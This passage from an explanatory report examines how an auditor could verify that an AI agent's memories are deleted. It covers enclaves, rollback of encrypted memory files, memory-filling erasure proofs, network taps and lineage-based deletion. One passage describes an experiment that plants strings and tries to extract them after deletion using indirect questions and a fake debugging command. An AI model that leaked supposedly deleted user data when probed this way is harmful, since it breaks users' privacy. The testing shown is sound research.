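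Google's arrangement protects well against an employee who wants to read Alice's messages, but much less well against Google itself, which is what a suspicious auditor would worry about. Apple and Meta have the user's device decide whether to trust a server by checking it against a log, so a modified server would either fail the check or leave a public trace. Both companies can still change the app that does the checking, which is another reason to audit the app.

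### Whether any of this covers long-term memory

The three design documents describe systems that process a request or a session and then discard the data. None describes protected servers that keep memories between sessions. The documents' promises are therefore evidence about resets, but they don't show that an enclave can keep a memory for 30 days and then reliably delete it.

Meta's system allows conversations of several turns by having the user's device keep the conversation and resend it with every request. If Alice's assistant worked this way, her phone would be the memory store, and the operator would have nothing to delete. This works well for privacy, since Alice controls the phone, but less well for a rule that limits what an agent may accumulate, because notes and skills could build up on devices that no auditor examines.

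Some products go further and don't keep the history. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* (2026) describes a mode, announced in May, in which conversations disappear by default and Meta doesn't save them. With this mode, Alice would have to give her assistant the door code again each time.

The promise not to retain data also depends on what the system is used for. When Apple presented its design, Trail of Bits commented in *PCC* (2024) that the promise could hold if the servers only ran models. If Apple also trained models there, the data would leave traces in the weights. Apple's document mentions only running models.

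### An approved program with an old memory

If an operator adds long-term memory to an enclave, the memories have to survive restarts, so the enclave saves them in an encrypted file on the operator's disk. The operator can't read the file, because the key server gives the key only to an enclave with approved software, but the operator can still copy the file.

On day 29, a cheating operator copies the file. On day 30, the enclave deletes Alice's memories and saves a new version. After the auditor's visit on day 31, the operator puts the old file back and restarts the enclave. The chip is genuine and the program is the approved one, so the attestation is valid and the key server releases the key. The assistant now has the door code again, without the operator forging anything. An honest operator could cause the same result by restoring a backup after a disk failure.

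The random number in the attestation doesn't help. It shows that the report is new, but the data may still be old.

#### A clock the operator cannot set

One remedy is for the program to compare each memory's date with the current date and reject anything older than 30 days. If the enclave opened the old file on day 31, it would reject everything from day 0. The program can't rely on the host computer's clock, since the operator could set it back to day 29.

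Meta's system already contains a suitable clock, which it uses to reject outdated software. AMD's processors give the virtual machine a count of elapsed time that the host can't influence. At start-up, the virtual machine combines this count with an authenticated time from a network time service. Requests from the phone also carry a time, and the server uses whichever is later. To set the clock back, an operator would have to defeat the time service's protections and also make the phone send a wrong time.

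The drawback is that the enclave depends on the time service. If it can't reach the service at start-up, a strict program has to keep the memories locked, and Alice's assistant stops working until the connection returns.

#### A counter that cannot run backwards

The program can use a clock to enforce expiry, but not to enforce a deletion that Alice requests early. Suppose she asks the assistant on day 10 to forget the code. On day 11, the operator restores a file from day 9, which still contains it. The memory is only 11 days old, so it passes the expiry check.

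To detect this, the enclave needs a counter that can only increase, kept where the operator can't reset it. Whenever the memories change, the enclave raises the counter by one and writes the new number into the file. If the file from day 9 has the number 405 and the counter is now at 413, the enclave detects that the file is out of date and doesn't open it.

An enclave that checks the counter only at start-up can miss a later deletion. The operator could start two enclaves from the same current file and send Alice's deletion request to just one. The other would keep the door code in its working memory until it next checked the counter. In a careful design, each enclave therefore checks the counter before every answer, or at least at short intervals.

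Counters make the system slower and more fragile. Each change to a memory has to wait for the counter, and agents may write memories constantly. If the machine fails after raising the counter but before saving the file, the newest saved file appears out of date and the enclave locks Alice out of her memories. For the same reason, the enclave rejects every backup, including the one an honest operator needs after a disk failure.

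An outside party could reduce this last problem by keeping a list of deletions, which the enclave would apply to any restored backup before answering questions. The auditor or another company could also hold the counter, so that it survives if the machine breaks. In both cases the assistant depends on somebody else's server being available.

#### Letting a restart erase everything

A simpler approach is to give up memory that survives restarts. Anjuna's *Security overview of an AMD SEV Confidential VM's ephemeral disk* describes a product that keeps the disk's encryption key only in the virtual machine's protected working memory. As on Apple's servers, a restart destroys the key, so an old copy of the disk is unreadable.

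This doesn't suit an assistant that should remember Alice's preferences for a month, because software updates alone would erase its memory every week or so. But it does suit a rule that requires regular resets. An enclave with a trusted clock could shut itself down after a fixed time, and the auditor would only have to confirm that the approved program does this and cannot save anything elsewhere.

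#### Old versions of the program

A trusted clock and counter help only if the program checks them. If an earlier version had a fault that made it ignore expiry dates, the operator could run that version instead, so approvals of program versions have to expire too. Meta gives its base images a lifetime of weeks and can withdraw a faulty one sooner by adding it to a revocation list. It publishes a new list every three hours, and each signed list is valid for 24 hours. An operator could therefore keep using a faulty version for up to a day by presenting the last list from before the withdrawal.

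The key server for the memories would need the same rules. An operator that could secretly approve new versions could approve one that copies the memories out. Each approval should therefore appear in a public log before the key server acts on it.

### When the operator owns the machine

Everything above assumes that nobody can extract secrets from the chip, but researchers have shown many times that it can be done. Monfared and colleagues list attacks on Intel's and AMD's enclaves that exploited the processor's internal workings or deliberately caused faults, and they cite recent work that defeated NVIDIA's confidential computing at low cost. Trail of Bits also refers to recently published physical attacks on AMD's and Intel's enclave technologies, including AMD's SEV-SNP, which Meta uses, and Intel's TDX, which Apple uses in Google's data centres.

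Manufacturers fix some flaws with new firmware, and a phone can reject a chip that hasn't been updated. But manufacturers don't claim to stop every attack. According to Monfared and colleagues, NVIDIA treats advanced physical attacks as out of scope, along with advanced side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from signs such as timing. Meta notes that AMD also excludes some side-channel attacks, and Trail of Bits says AMD's protection doesn't fully cover advanced physical attacks.

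These exclusions are reasonable for most customers. A hospital that rents a cloud server worries mainly about hackers and rogue administrators, and it trusts the provider to keep the building secure. But in an audit of deletion, the party under suspicion may own the building. It could then take its time opening the machine without triggering an alarm, unless someone else had installed one.

The damage may extend beyond one machine. An operator who extracted the key a chip uses to sign its reports could sign a report for an approved program while running a different one. Alice's phone would verify the signature and send the door code. This would undermine the clock and the counter as well, because the program that was supposed to check them would not be running.

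The companies have added defences outside the chip. Meta publishes a list of the machines it has authorised, so a key stolen from any other AMD processor should be rejected. The list offers less protection against Meta itself, because Meta decides which machines are on it. Apple photographs the components of its servers at high resolution, then seals each server and activates a tamper switch. An outside observer monitors further checks when the servers reach the data centre.

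Apple's June 2026 paper *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a permanent record of all the hardware for the servers in Google's data centres. The attestation must rest on at least two independent manufacturers wherever a compromised component could leak user data. Apple says it doesn't rely on confidential computing alone. It planned to phase in the full set of protections over the summer.

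This arrangement also divides control between two companies. Google owns the machines and has physical access to them, but it can't approve the programs they run, which is Apple's job. An operator of AI agents could do the same by renting protected machines from another company. The auditor would then have to trust that the two companies aren't colluding, which is often easier than trusting one company that controls everything.

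All three companies also send requests through a third-party relay that hides the user's internet address, so an attacker who controlled one server could not easily steer a particular user's requests to it. This protects individuals from targeted spying, but it doesn't stop an operator from keeping everyone's data, which requires no targeting. Long-term memory also makes this anonymity harder to maintain, because the system has to find the same person's memories each time they use it.

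Even so, attested hardware makes cheating harder to do and harder to excuse. On day 29, one administrator can copy an ordinary database in a few minutes, and the operator can later blame a faulty backup job. Physically defeating an enclave takes specialists and equipment, and nobody could mistake it for an accident. This may be enough to deter a company that fears exposure.

Attested hardware is unlikely to satisfy rival governments. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, considers security features in AI chips as one of six ways for states to check each other's compliance. Its authors expect such features could eventually leave the smallest margin of error. For now, they see unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges, such as suppliers that one side doesn't trust. Some existing chips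 might also have to be replaced. A government that controls the factory could have a hidden channel for leaking data built into the chip before any auditor sees it, and the chip's signature would still be genuine.

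## The view that only overwriting all memory under challenge counts as proof

Even a genuine chip's signature can mislead, so researchers who study agreements between rival states look for evidence that depends on neither the operator's word nor its hardware. They include the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the engineering firm Amodo Design and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. They want proof to rest on physical limits on how much data a machine can hold, how fast a processor can calculate and how quickly a signal can travel. Overwriting the whole machine uses these limits to leave no space for Alice's door code.

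### Why rivals cannot share a trusted chip

Cankaya, who wrote MIRI's reference design, points to research on sabotaging chips during manufacture by changing only the distribution of dopants, the impurities that control how silicon conducts. This adds no components and leaves the layout unchanged, so it is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides can trust, but in Cankaya's assessment they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

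His design therefore has no shared processor. Each side brings its own computers, which check each other's results, and both sides need to trust only simple optical parts, such as a splitter made of fused glass fibres that an inspector can examine under a microscope.

An auditor who has only a network connection to the operator is in a much weaker position. In *Proving Erasure*, Coiteux-Roy and Wolf (2019) observe that it seems impossible to certify that a remote host does not leak its users' data, and investigate whether quantum mechanics could help. Without quantum methods, the auditor has to try to fill the operator's memory so that no room is left for a copy.

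### Filling a memory and then questioning it

In 2010, Perito and Tsudik introduced the first software protocol of this kind, called a proof of secure erasure, to clean small devices before installing new software. Malware might have infected such a device, so they could not trust anything it reported about itself. Their auditor sent the device enough random data to fill its memory, and the device returned a short code calculated from all of that data. Random data cannot be compressed, so a device that kept anything else would not have had room for all of it.

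Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, describe a similar protocol:

1. The auditor sends random data as large as the device's memory, and the device stores it.
2. The auditor picks a location at random, asks for the block of data stored there, and times the reply.
3. The auditor repeats this many times, choosing a new location each time.
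4. The device passes only if every reply is correct and arrives before the deadline.

Suppose the memory has m blocks, the auditor makes r challenges, and a cheating operator reserves y bits for something else. Bursuc and colleagues prove that

probability of passing ≤ (1 − 1/m)^r + 2^(−y)

The first term covers a cheater that gets only one block wrong, which a random challenge hits with probability 1/m. The second covers a cheater that guesses the missing bits correctly. A cheater that reserves more space is easier to catch. If it keeps 1 per cent of the memory for itself, it fails about one challenge in 100, so 300 challenges catch it about 95 per cent of the time.

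Without the deadline, the device could forward each question to an accomplice that had stored the random data. According to *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025), every software protocol up to 2019 assumed that the device was isolated during the test. To isolate it, an auditor might have to put it in a metal cage or jam its radio. Bursuc and colleagues instead let the accomplice communicate freely with the device between challenges, provided the accomplice is too far away to help between a question and its reply.

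### How a graph replaces the transfer

Sending as much data as the memory holds is impractical for large machines. Amodo puts the memory and storage of a full rack of AI servers at about 500 terabytes, which would take two to three hours to send over a link of 400 gigabits per second. *Efficient Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2014) describes earlier protocols as requiring either as much communication as the memory holds or computation that grows with the square of the memory size, and introduces two protocols that avoid both.

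In the graph-based protocol of Bursuc and colleagues, the auditor sends only a short random seed, and the device generates the filling itself. The seed determines a hash function H. The device then works through a graph, a set of numbered nodes joined by one-way links, and calculates a label for each node from the labels of the nodes that lead to it (its parents):

L(n) = H(n, L(p₁), …, L(pₖ))

Here n is the node's number and p₁ to pₖ are its parents. The device fills its memory with some of these labels, and the auditor asks for a random selection.

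The graph must make discarded labels slow to recalculate. If label 3 depended only on labels 1 and 2, a cheater could discard it, put the door code in its place, and recalculate the label almost instantly if the auditor asked for it. Bursuc and colleagues therefore use a depth-robust graph, which still contains a long path after someone removes a large share of its nodes. A cheater that has discarded labels will eventually have to recalculate a long chain of them one after another, and will miss the deadline. The device can build the graph almost entirely within the memory it is filling, so it needs little extra space.

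These savings require a stronger assumption, because the proof for graphs treats H as an ideal random function. The proof for random data holds even against a cheater with unlimited computing power.

*Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* reports tests of seven protocols on three small internet-connected devices. All seven protocols were feasible, although slow devices took several seconds. An AI server has far more memory to fill.

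### Amodo's measurements and estimates

samdorey, in *Memory Wipes*, reports Amodo's 2026 experiments on a server with NVIDIA H200 graphics processors. The firm's aim was a wipe that takes minutes and doesn't require the auditor to trust the hardware.

At 32 bytes per label, 130 GiB of memory holds about 4.4 billion labels. To produce that many labels that are hard enough to recalculate, the device must also compute and discard far more intermediate labels. The total is 9.1 trillion for a single graph. Computing them takes about 220,000 seconds, or roughly 61 hours, at the 40.9 million hashes per second that Amodo measured on the server's main processor.

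Splitting the memory into chunks, each with its own smaller graph, is much faster. The graphs must still be deep enough that a cheater can't rebuild a discarded label before the deadline. Amodo assumed a deadline of one millisecond, in which a cheater could compute 40,900 hashes. The design allows only powers of two for the number of hashes needed to rebuild a label, and the next one up is 65,536. The protocol therefore holds because

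40,900 < 65,536

Each of these graphs also produces 65,536 labels, which fill 2 MiB, so filling 130 GiB takes 66,560 graphs. Smaller graphs need fewer intermediate labels, and different parts of the processor can work on different graphs at once. However, a cheater whose hidden processor computed this hash more than 1.6 times as fast could rebuild a label in time. To prevent this, the auditor would have to know what hardware is present or set a shorter deadline.

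Amodo then scaled its results up to a compute tray of NVIDIA's GB200, a removable server unit that combines ordinary and graphics processors. The main figures rest on different kinds of evidence:

| Task | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Wipe a Raspberry Pi 5, a very small computer | Over 1,900 MB of 2 GB, plus an attached disk | Measured |
| Fill 130 GiB using one graph | About 61 hours | Calculated from a measured hash rate |
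| Fill a 1 TB disk | About 1 hour 35 minutes | Measured |
| Fill a GB200 tray, without disks | 43 minutes | Scaled up from tests on the H200 server |
| Fill a GB200 tray, with 15 TB of disks | Over 24 hours | Scaled up from one disk |

The disk is slow because only a small part of it can accept data at the advertised speed. After about 12 GiB, the rate fell from 4,000 megabytes per second to between 70 and 180. Writing to several disks in parallel might help, but Amodo has not yet tested this.

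Amodo also had to correct its first published results. Only labels that are hard to recalculate count towards the proof, and the original calculation of the wipe time left out part of that requirement. The figures above are the corrected ones, but they cover only the filling, since samdorey gives no timings yet for the challenges that follow. Independent cryptographers should examine the function that Amodo uses on the main processor. Amodo chose it for speed and acknowledges that it isn't a cryptographic hash, but considers it close enough to the ideal random function that the proof requires.

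### Why the operator must wipe everything at once

If the operator wiped disks or servers one at a time, it could move Alice's memories onto one it had already wiped. The auditor must therefore fill every connected disk and processor before issuing any challenges, then challenge unpredictable locations across all of them. Network switches also contain memory, and Amodo has not yet worked out how to wipe it.

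A short enough deadline would in theory expose a server that fetches its answers from a neighbour, but one millisecond is far too long. Cankaya estimates that a server reads its own main memory in about 0.1 microseconds and another server's in one or two microseconds. A cheater could therefore query a neighbour hundreds of times before the deadline. Light in a glass fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so even a machine in a nearby city might answer in time.

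Amodo deliberately allowed a generous one millisecond for recalculation, and an auditor could set a stricter limit. But as far as Cankaya knows, nobody has shown that a probe on the network can distinguish a server's own memory from its neighbour's. Until somebody does, the auditor has to disconnect the machines or wipe the whole connected group together.

### What a wipe can leave behind

The program that carries out the wipe cannot overwrite itself, and it needs an operating system, drivers and some working space. Amodo left roughly 100 MB of the Raspberry Pi's memory untouched, and expects to leave less than 1 GiB on large servers. Disks may also have reserve capacity that ordinary commands can't reach, which Cankaya lists as an open problem. The auditor must also know how much memory each machine really has, because the test would not cover a hidden extra chip.

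Researchers developed these methods mainly to detect secret training runs and unapproved models, which involve huge amounts of data. Agent memory is much smaller. A remainder of 1 GiB is too small for the weights of a large model, but it could hold more than 100 million words of notes, which is probably enough for everything Alice's assistant has ever written about her.

Small secrets are also hard to detect with random challenges. The next table shows how many challenges an auditor needs for a 95 per cent chance of catching a cheater on a machine with 130 GiB, and how long they take at one per millisecond.

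| Data the cheater keeps | Challenges needed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 GB | About 420 | Under half a second |
| 1 MB | About 420,000 | 7 minutes |
| 32 bytes (one label) | About 13 billion | 5 months |

Alice's five-digit door code needs only 17 bits, so it fits within one label. A wipe under challenge can show that an operator kept no large store of memories in the tested space, but it can't practically show that a single door code is gone.

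### Closing the exits with network taps

Wiping every server in the data centre on day 31 would not affect a copy that the operator moved to another building on day 29. The wipe can prove deletion only if the auditor also knows what data left the building beforehand.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring every cable between a data centre and the outside world. A network tap on each cable hashes all the traffic and sends the auditor only the hashes, while the operator keeps the traffic. Later the auditor picks some of the hashes, and the operator must supply the matching data to a sealed group of computers inside the data centre, which checks it without showing it to the auditor. The operator fails the audit if it can't supply data that matches the hashes.

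The operator worries that the tap might leak its secrets, so an optical splitter gives the operator a copy of everything the tap sends to the auditor. The operator can then recalculate the hashes to confirm that they contain nothing else.

Hashing alone does not stop the operator from hiding messages in the timing of traffic, or in the parts of network addresses and counters that software can choose freely. The proposed device changes the timing and overwrites those parts with random numbers that both sides generate together. Ordinary commercial equipment would not be enough, although stock exchanges and telephone companies already use taps on a large scale.

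The design for the combined device dates from April 2026. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration model to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. It would have to handle millions of data packets per second on a single fast link. Researchers at Rice University have built a device that removes hidden messages from network traffic, but it uses a reprogrammable switch. For a treaty, Cankaya would prefer fixed circuits, which nobody has yet built for this purpose. Baker and colleagues also list designing and manufacturing suitable taps among the unsolved problems.

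If working taps had been in place since day 0, the copy the operator sent out on day 29 would have left a permanent trace. But here too, a limit that keeps a large model from leaking can let a small secret through. Cankaya considers it realistic to keep hidden channels, such as radio signals or fluctuations in the power supply, below a few kilobits per second, but not to eliminate them. One kilobit per second is too slow for smuggling out a large model, but it is enough to send about 11 megabytes in a day, or the door code in a fraction of a second. The operator could also hide the code in an ordinary reply to a customer. In one of Cankaya's examples, an AI service answers 17 billion requests a day, and checking 11,000 of them covers only about one in 1.6 million.

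Keeping traffic records also conflicts with Alice's wish to have her message erased. The message reached the data centre through a tapped cable, so the operator must keep the original for as long as the auditor may ask for it. If that period is longer than 30 days, the system that verifies deletion requires the operator to keep the door code. The parties could shorten the period or encrypt the records under a shared key, but either would add conditions to the audit.

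Taps cannot detect a drive that an employee carries out in a bag. Cankaya therefore wants continuous monitoring of everyone who enters or leaves and of the equipment they touch. Taps also provide no information about data centres that the operator never declared. Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task, for which states would have to rely on methods such as intelligence work and whistleblowers.

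### Resetting an agent and checking what comes back

A wipe erases the agent's program and the model's weights along with its memories, so the operator has to reload the program and weights. If the auditor doesn't check this step, the operator could restore the door code from a backup, even after a perfect wipe.

A full reset is simple to check. Before day 0, the operator gives the auditor hashes of the weights, the program and the settings. After the wipe, the operator may load only files that match those hashes. These files existed before Alice told anyone her code, so they cannot contain it, and the auditor doesn't have to inspect them. If the files also predate everything else the agent has learned since its release, the agent starts again as the system that evaluators tested. The taps can record whether the agent later retrieves old notes from outside.

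Removing one expired memory is much harder. The operator has to wipe everything and then reload the memories Alice still wants. Her assistant wrote many of these after day 0, so earlier hashes don't cover them, and any of them might contain the code.

The auditor could search the memories in the sealed environment before the operator reloads them, without relying on the operator's machine. *SuperLocalMemory 4.0* (2026) describes similar software on the operator's side, which searches every store again after an erasure and marks the deletion complete only if it finds the item in none of them. But a search for the deleted record might miss a summary or profile entry that repeats the code in other words.

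Recreating the surviving memories would be a stronger check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that a data centre trusted by both sides could rerun a declared computation and report only whether the result matches. For Alice's assistant, the trusted computers would give the model only the messages that are allowed to remain and ask it to write each memory again. If a profile entry comes out exactly the same, none of its content came from the erased message. If it differs, the operator has to replace it with the new version.

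This works only if the computers can reproduce the model's output exactly, and small differences in rounding can change it. Cankaya argues that they can reproduce it if the operator records details such as the type of chip, the software versions and the number of requests the model processed together. He has demonstrated the method on a small open model, Qwen3 4B. As with re-derivation in Linera, the operator would also have to keep the original messages, and a full record of what the model saw each time it wrote a memory.

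### What it would cost and whom it would disturb

A GB200 tray that is out of service for 43 minutes once a month loses about 0.1 per cent of its working time. Overwriting the disks as well raises the loss to more than 3 per cent. Agent memory usually sits in databases on disks, so the higher figure is more relevant unless operators keep those databases on separate machines, which would then need their own wipe.

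A rule that every memory expires after exactly 30 days is even harder to meet. Some memory reaches that age every day, so the operator would have to wipe and reload the system daily. At current disk speeds, each wipe would take the whole day. A monthly reset is feasible, but a daily one would require much faster storage or a way to wipe only part of the system. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers wiping memory every few minutes so that developers can't save and use the results of secret training. Amodo's estimate of how long a wipe takes is well above that, even without disks.

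Cankaya's target is for the taps, sensors and auditing computers to cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware they monitor, and ideally less than 1 per cent. He thinks that governments and companies will not accept them if they cost 10 per cent or more. He wants to fit the equipment to existing data centres within weeks or months.

Operators may object more to the intrusion than to the price. They would have to admit guards and inspectors, allow their cabling to be examined and store their customers' traffic in readable form. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that some of the information in such a trusted data centre could be as sensitive as the locations of nuclear weapons. Baker and colleagues add that verification could concentrate power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Users' data would also be at risk.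 The server that holds Alice's memories probably holds those of thousands of other users, so an audit of her one request would interrupt the service and expose everyone's records, including hers.

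## Whether deletion must reach what was written or trained from a memory

An operator that wipes a machine and reloads it has to decide which of Alice's memories may come back. An auditor faces the same decision with every kind of evidence, because confirming that forbidden data are gone first requires defining which data are forbidden. On the narrow reading, a memory limit covers only the stored record, here Alice's message of day 0, while on the wide reading it also covers whatever the system made from that record.

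Suppose that by day 31 the assistant has also saved a procedure for letting in the cleaner, with the door code in it, and that the operator has copied Alice's message into a training dataset. The two readings then differ as follows:

| Item | Narrow reading | Wide reading | What the auditor examines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's message and its embedding | Must go | Must go | One numbered record |
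| Summary, fact and profile entry | May stay | Must go, or return without the code | The lineage |
| Procedure for the cleaner | May stay | Must go, or return without the code | The lineage and the agent's behaviour |
| Links in the search index | May stay | Must show no trace of the message | The index |
| Training example | May stay | Must go | The dataset |
| Weights trained on the example | May stay | Disputed | The training records |

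### The case for each reading

The narrow reading, that deletion covers only the record itself, has a clear boundary. Each record has a number, so the operator knows when deletion is finished and the auditor can look the number up in each store. Users can also decide what else to delete. Alice may want to delete an embarrassing conversation but keep the fact that she is vegetarian, which the assistant learned from it. The narrow reading also avoids the loss of other data. Tests of Linera's lineage-based keys showed that this loss can be severe when the system counts everything the model saw as a source.

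The main argument for the wide reading is that a door code copied into a profile works just as well as the one in the original message. A narrow rule is also easy to evade, since an operator could summarise every conversation on day 29 and delete the originals on day 30. The narrow reading makes little sense for a rule against learning after deployment, because such a rule aims to limit the agent's skills, and old transcripts matter mainly as material for them. Ding and colleagues list five properties that any persistent agent should preserve, one of which is that deletions spread to derived records.

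Privacy law may make the difference smaller than it looks. A summary that contains Alice's code is arguably personal data in its own right, so she could ask for its erasure directly if she knew it existed.

Anthropic has used both approaches in its Claude assistant. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that in the older version of Claude's memory, deleting a conversation also removed it from Claude's summary of the user within 24 hours. In the newer version, the memories remain and the user has to delete them separately, which is practical because users can see the remembered topics in a list. However, Anthropic doesn't log the changes that individual members of an organisation make to their memories, so an auditor could not confirm from the logs that a particular member had deleted one.

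OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* also treats a chat and a saved memory made from it as separate items. To remove a saved memory completely, the user has to delete it and the chat it came from, then check the memory summary, archived chats, stored files and connected apps. Under the wide reading, the operator would have to do this instead. It is hard for the user to do thoroughly, because OpenAI warns that the summary and the sources shown under a reply may be incomplete.

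### How much survives when only the original goes

In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches. They planted random strings, such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829, in long chat histories and had the agent store the raw messages, the key facts or a one-sentence summary of each session. They then deleted the strings in five ways and tried to extract them with direct questions, indirect questions and a fake debugging command.

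Their Forgetting Residue Score is the share of planted strings that the agent still repeats word for word after the deletion. They calculated it separately for the original messages and the summaries, and took the higher figure:

FRS = max(FRS of originals, FRS of summaries)

The results for Gemma 3 12B, an open model, with key-fact summaries were:

| Deletion mode | What the software did | Strings still recoverable |
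|---|---|---|
| No-op | Nothing | 21% |
| Raw only | Removed the string from the original message | 21% |
| Raw plus re-summarisation | Also rewrote the summary from the cleaned messages | 0% |
| Full purge | Removed the string everywhere and recomputed the embeddings | 0% |
| Tombstone redaction | Replaced the string everywhere with a redaction marker and recomputed the embeddings | 0% |

Deleting only the original therefore made no measurable difference. The agent still repeated 22 per cent of the strings with GPT-4o-mini, and 19 per cent when Gemma wrote one-sentence summaries. These rates were low only because the summaries had already dropped most of the strings. When the agent stored raw messages and nobody deleted anything, Gemma repeated 79 per cent of the strings. The agents in *AfterDeleteBench* leaked far more after a similar deletion because their summaries copied the messages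 word for word.

Real secrets, such as the fact that Alice has diabetes, would probably survive summarising more often than random strings such as XQ7-VIOLET-3829. In a separate test of the same agents, summarising reduced Gemma's recall of exact strings from about 0.40 to 0.37 but hardly affected its recall of facts that can be paraphrased.

The experiment provides good evidence that a deletion has to reach the summaries, but the zeros are weaker evidence that any of the three methods removes everything. In the purge and the redaction, the software was given the exact string to remove, and the scoring then looked for the same string, so neither step would detect a paraphrase. The deletion tests also used only 50 chat histories. Chen and colleagues give a confidence interval of 0.00 to 0.00, but they calculated it by resampling their results, and resampling nothing but zeros always gives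 zero. With 50 clean trials, the true rate could still be about 6 per cent.

### Removing every reply that drew on a message

Olga Ohrimenko's *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* proposes a system called DeLLM that automatically extends deletion to what was written from a deleted message. DeLLM sits between the user and the model and stores all their messages, while the model itself stores nothing. For each new question, DeLLM searches the store, gives the model up to five relevant messages, and records which ones it provided. These records form a graph with an arrow from each message to every reply the model wrote when given that message.

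Suppose Alice gives her door code in message 1 and the assistant acknowledges it in message 2. In message 3 she asks for a note to the cleaner. DeLLM retrieves message 1, and the model writes the note as message 4. Messages 5 and 6 are about a recipe. In message 7 she asks for a similar note to a plumber, and the model writes message 8 with message 4 in its context. When Alice deletes message 1, DeLLM follows the links from it to later messages and removes the whole lineage closure, which here is messages 1, 2, 4 and 8. The rule includes message 8 because the code could have reached it through message 4.

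The choice of context matters as much as the graph. Most chatbots show the model the latest exchange every time, so each reply depends on the one before it. If deleting a message also removed everything that depends on it, one deletion would remove every later reply. DeLLM avoids this by giving the model only messages that resemble the question.

Ohrimenko tested DeLLM on 100 invented people, each described in ten short statements, by asking for one statement to be deleted and then asking a question about it. Two small OpenAI models that kept the whole conversation and were only told to remove the statement still answered 96 and 98.5 per cent of these questions correctly. With DeLLM, both models answered 2.5 per cent correctly, close to the 1 to 1.7 per cent that models without memory got by guessing.

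In conversations of about 60 messages, DeLLM answered fewer ordinary questions with its smaller context than the models did with the full history. The share fell from 84 to 79 per cent with one model and from 76 to 69 per cent with the other. Sometimes the search missed the message that contained the answer. On a longer collection of invented author biographies, DeLLM did better than the models did with the full history, probably because there was less irrelevant text to process.

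After deletion, DeLLM still answered almost every question about the other statements, but this doesn't show that deletion preserves other useful information. Those statements were messages from the user, and the arrows in DeLLM's graph lead only to the model's replies, so following them could never have removed the statements. The experiment didn't measure how many useful replies disappeared, which is where Linera's losses occurred.

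Operators could choose a rule between the narrow and wide readings. Ohrimenko suggests removing only replies generated with the message directly in view, removing all replies reached by following the arrows for a fixed number of steps, or keeping replies that the message influenced little. An auditor could easily check a limit on the number of steps, though in Alice's case a limit of one would leave the code in the plumber's note. A rule based on influence would fit the purpose better, but the auditor would need to trust the method that estimates influence.

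### When the lineage is incomplete

Many stores have no lineage, because the software didn't record it or because the conversations came from elsewhere. The operator can then only search for messages similar to the one it wants to delete. Ohrimenko tried this on conversations between two people, for which no lineage had been recorded. When only very similar messages were deleted, the model could still answer 40 per cent of the questions about the deleted messages. Deleting less similar messages as well reduced this to 18 per cent, not far above the 13 per cent for a model without memory.

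The operator can't choose the right standard in advance. For 20 of the invented people, the model could still answer about 80 and 50 per cent of the questions under the same two settings. Searching broadly enough to match DeLLM for those people removed so many unrelated messages that the model could answer only 25.8 per cent of the questions about facts it was meant to keep.

Even a complete graph omits links that exist only in the user's mind. In Ohrimenko's example, a user writes that she lives in Paris and later mentions running beside the Seine. The model wrote neither message, so no arrow connects them. DeLLM could show the user everything it proposes to delete, with the reason for each item, and let her add or remove messages. An auditor could use the same list to see what the operator was supposed to delete.

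### Inference from what remains and from what is missing

Deleted information may also be recoverable from records that were not derived from it. *Inference-Aware & Privacy-Preserving Deletion in Databases* (Chakraborty, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a staff table of five people. Three of them are software engineers at the same level in the same team, and all three are in pay band B4. If one of these engineers asks the company to delete her pay band, anyone can still guess it from the other two, even though the company has deleted the entry completely and had never copied it into anyone else's record.

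The company could block the guess by deleting her team and job title as well. But the choice of what else to delete can also reveal information about her pay. Suppose team and title predict pay only from band B3 upwards. If the software deletes them only when they would reveal her pay, an observer who sees they are missing learns that she is probably in B3 or above. According to Chakraborty and colleagues, none of the deletion systems they compared controls what the pattern of deletions reveals.

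They propose judging a deletion by how much the remaining data and the pattern of deletions change what an observer believes. One possible target is what the observer could have inferred before the database stored the value. This doesn't require the operator to erase knowledge that people had anyway. A guarantee would have two parts:

total leakage ≤ leakage through known rules of inference + leakage through unknown ones

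An operator can calculate the known part from a list of rules, such as "team and title predict pay", but has to estimate the unknown part or report it as a remaining risk. New records can later strengthen a weak rule, so a guarantee that holds on day 31 may fail in month six.

A memory limit that counted every possible inference would be impossible to verify, because compliance would depend on what else an observer knows and how capable the observer's model is. But the limit should not ignore inference altogether, since the *MEMCUT* experiments found many secrets that a model could work out from a few surviving messages. A workable rule might name the inferences that the operator must test, the data it must test them on and the model it must use. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest a similar approach, with a signed statement of when the bytes disappeared and how much can still be inferred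 under a named set of rules.

The pattern of deletions can harm the user even though it doesn't show that the operator kept anything, so it is better handled by limiting who may see the evidence. A log that records the deletion of Alice's message together with the cleaner's and plumber's notes reveals something about her message, even if it contains only record numbers and labels. The operator should show the log to the auditor, who needs it to check the lineage, but should not make it public.

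### A changed search result is not necessarily a trace

Vector indexes raise a similar question. Many link each embedding to its nearest neighbours, and a search follows these links. Adding a record changes the links around it, and deleting the record usually doesn't restore them. *Ghost Echoes* (Mukkuzhi, Uwayisenga and colleagues, 2026) argues that a deleted record therefore still influences what the system retrieves.

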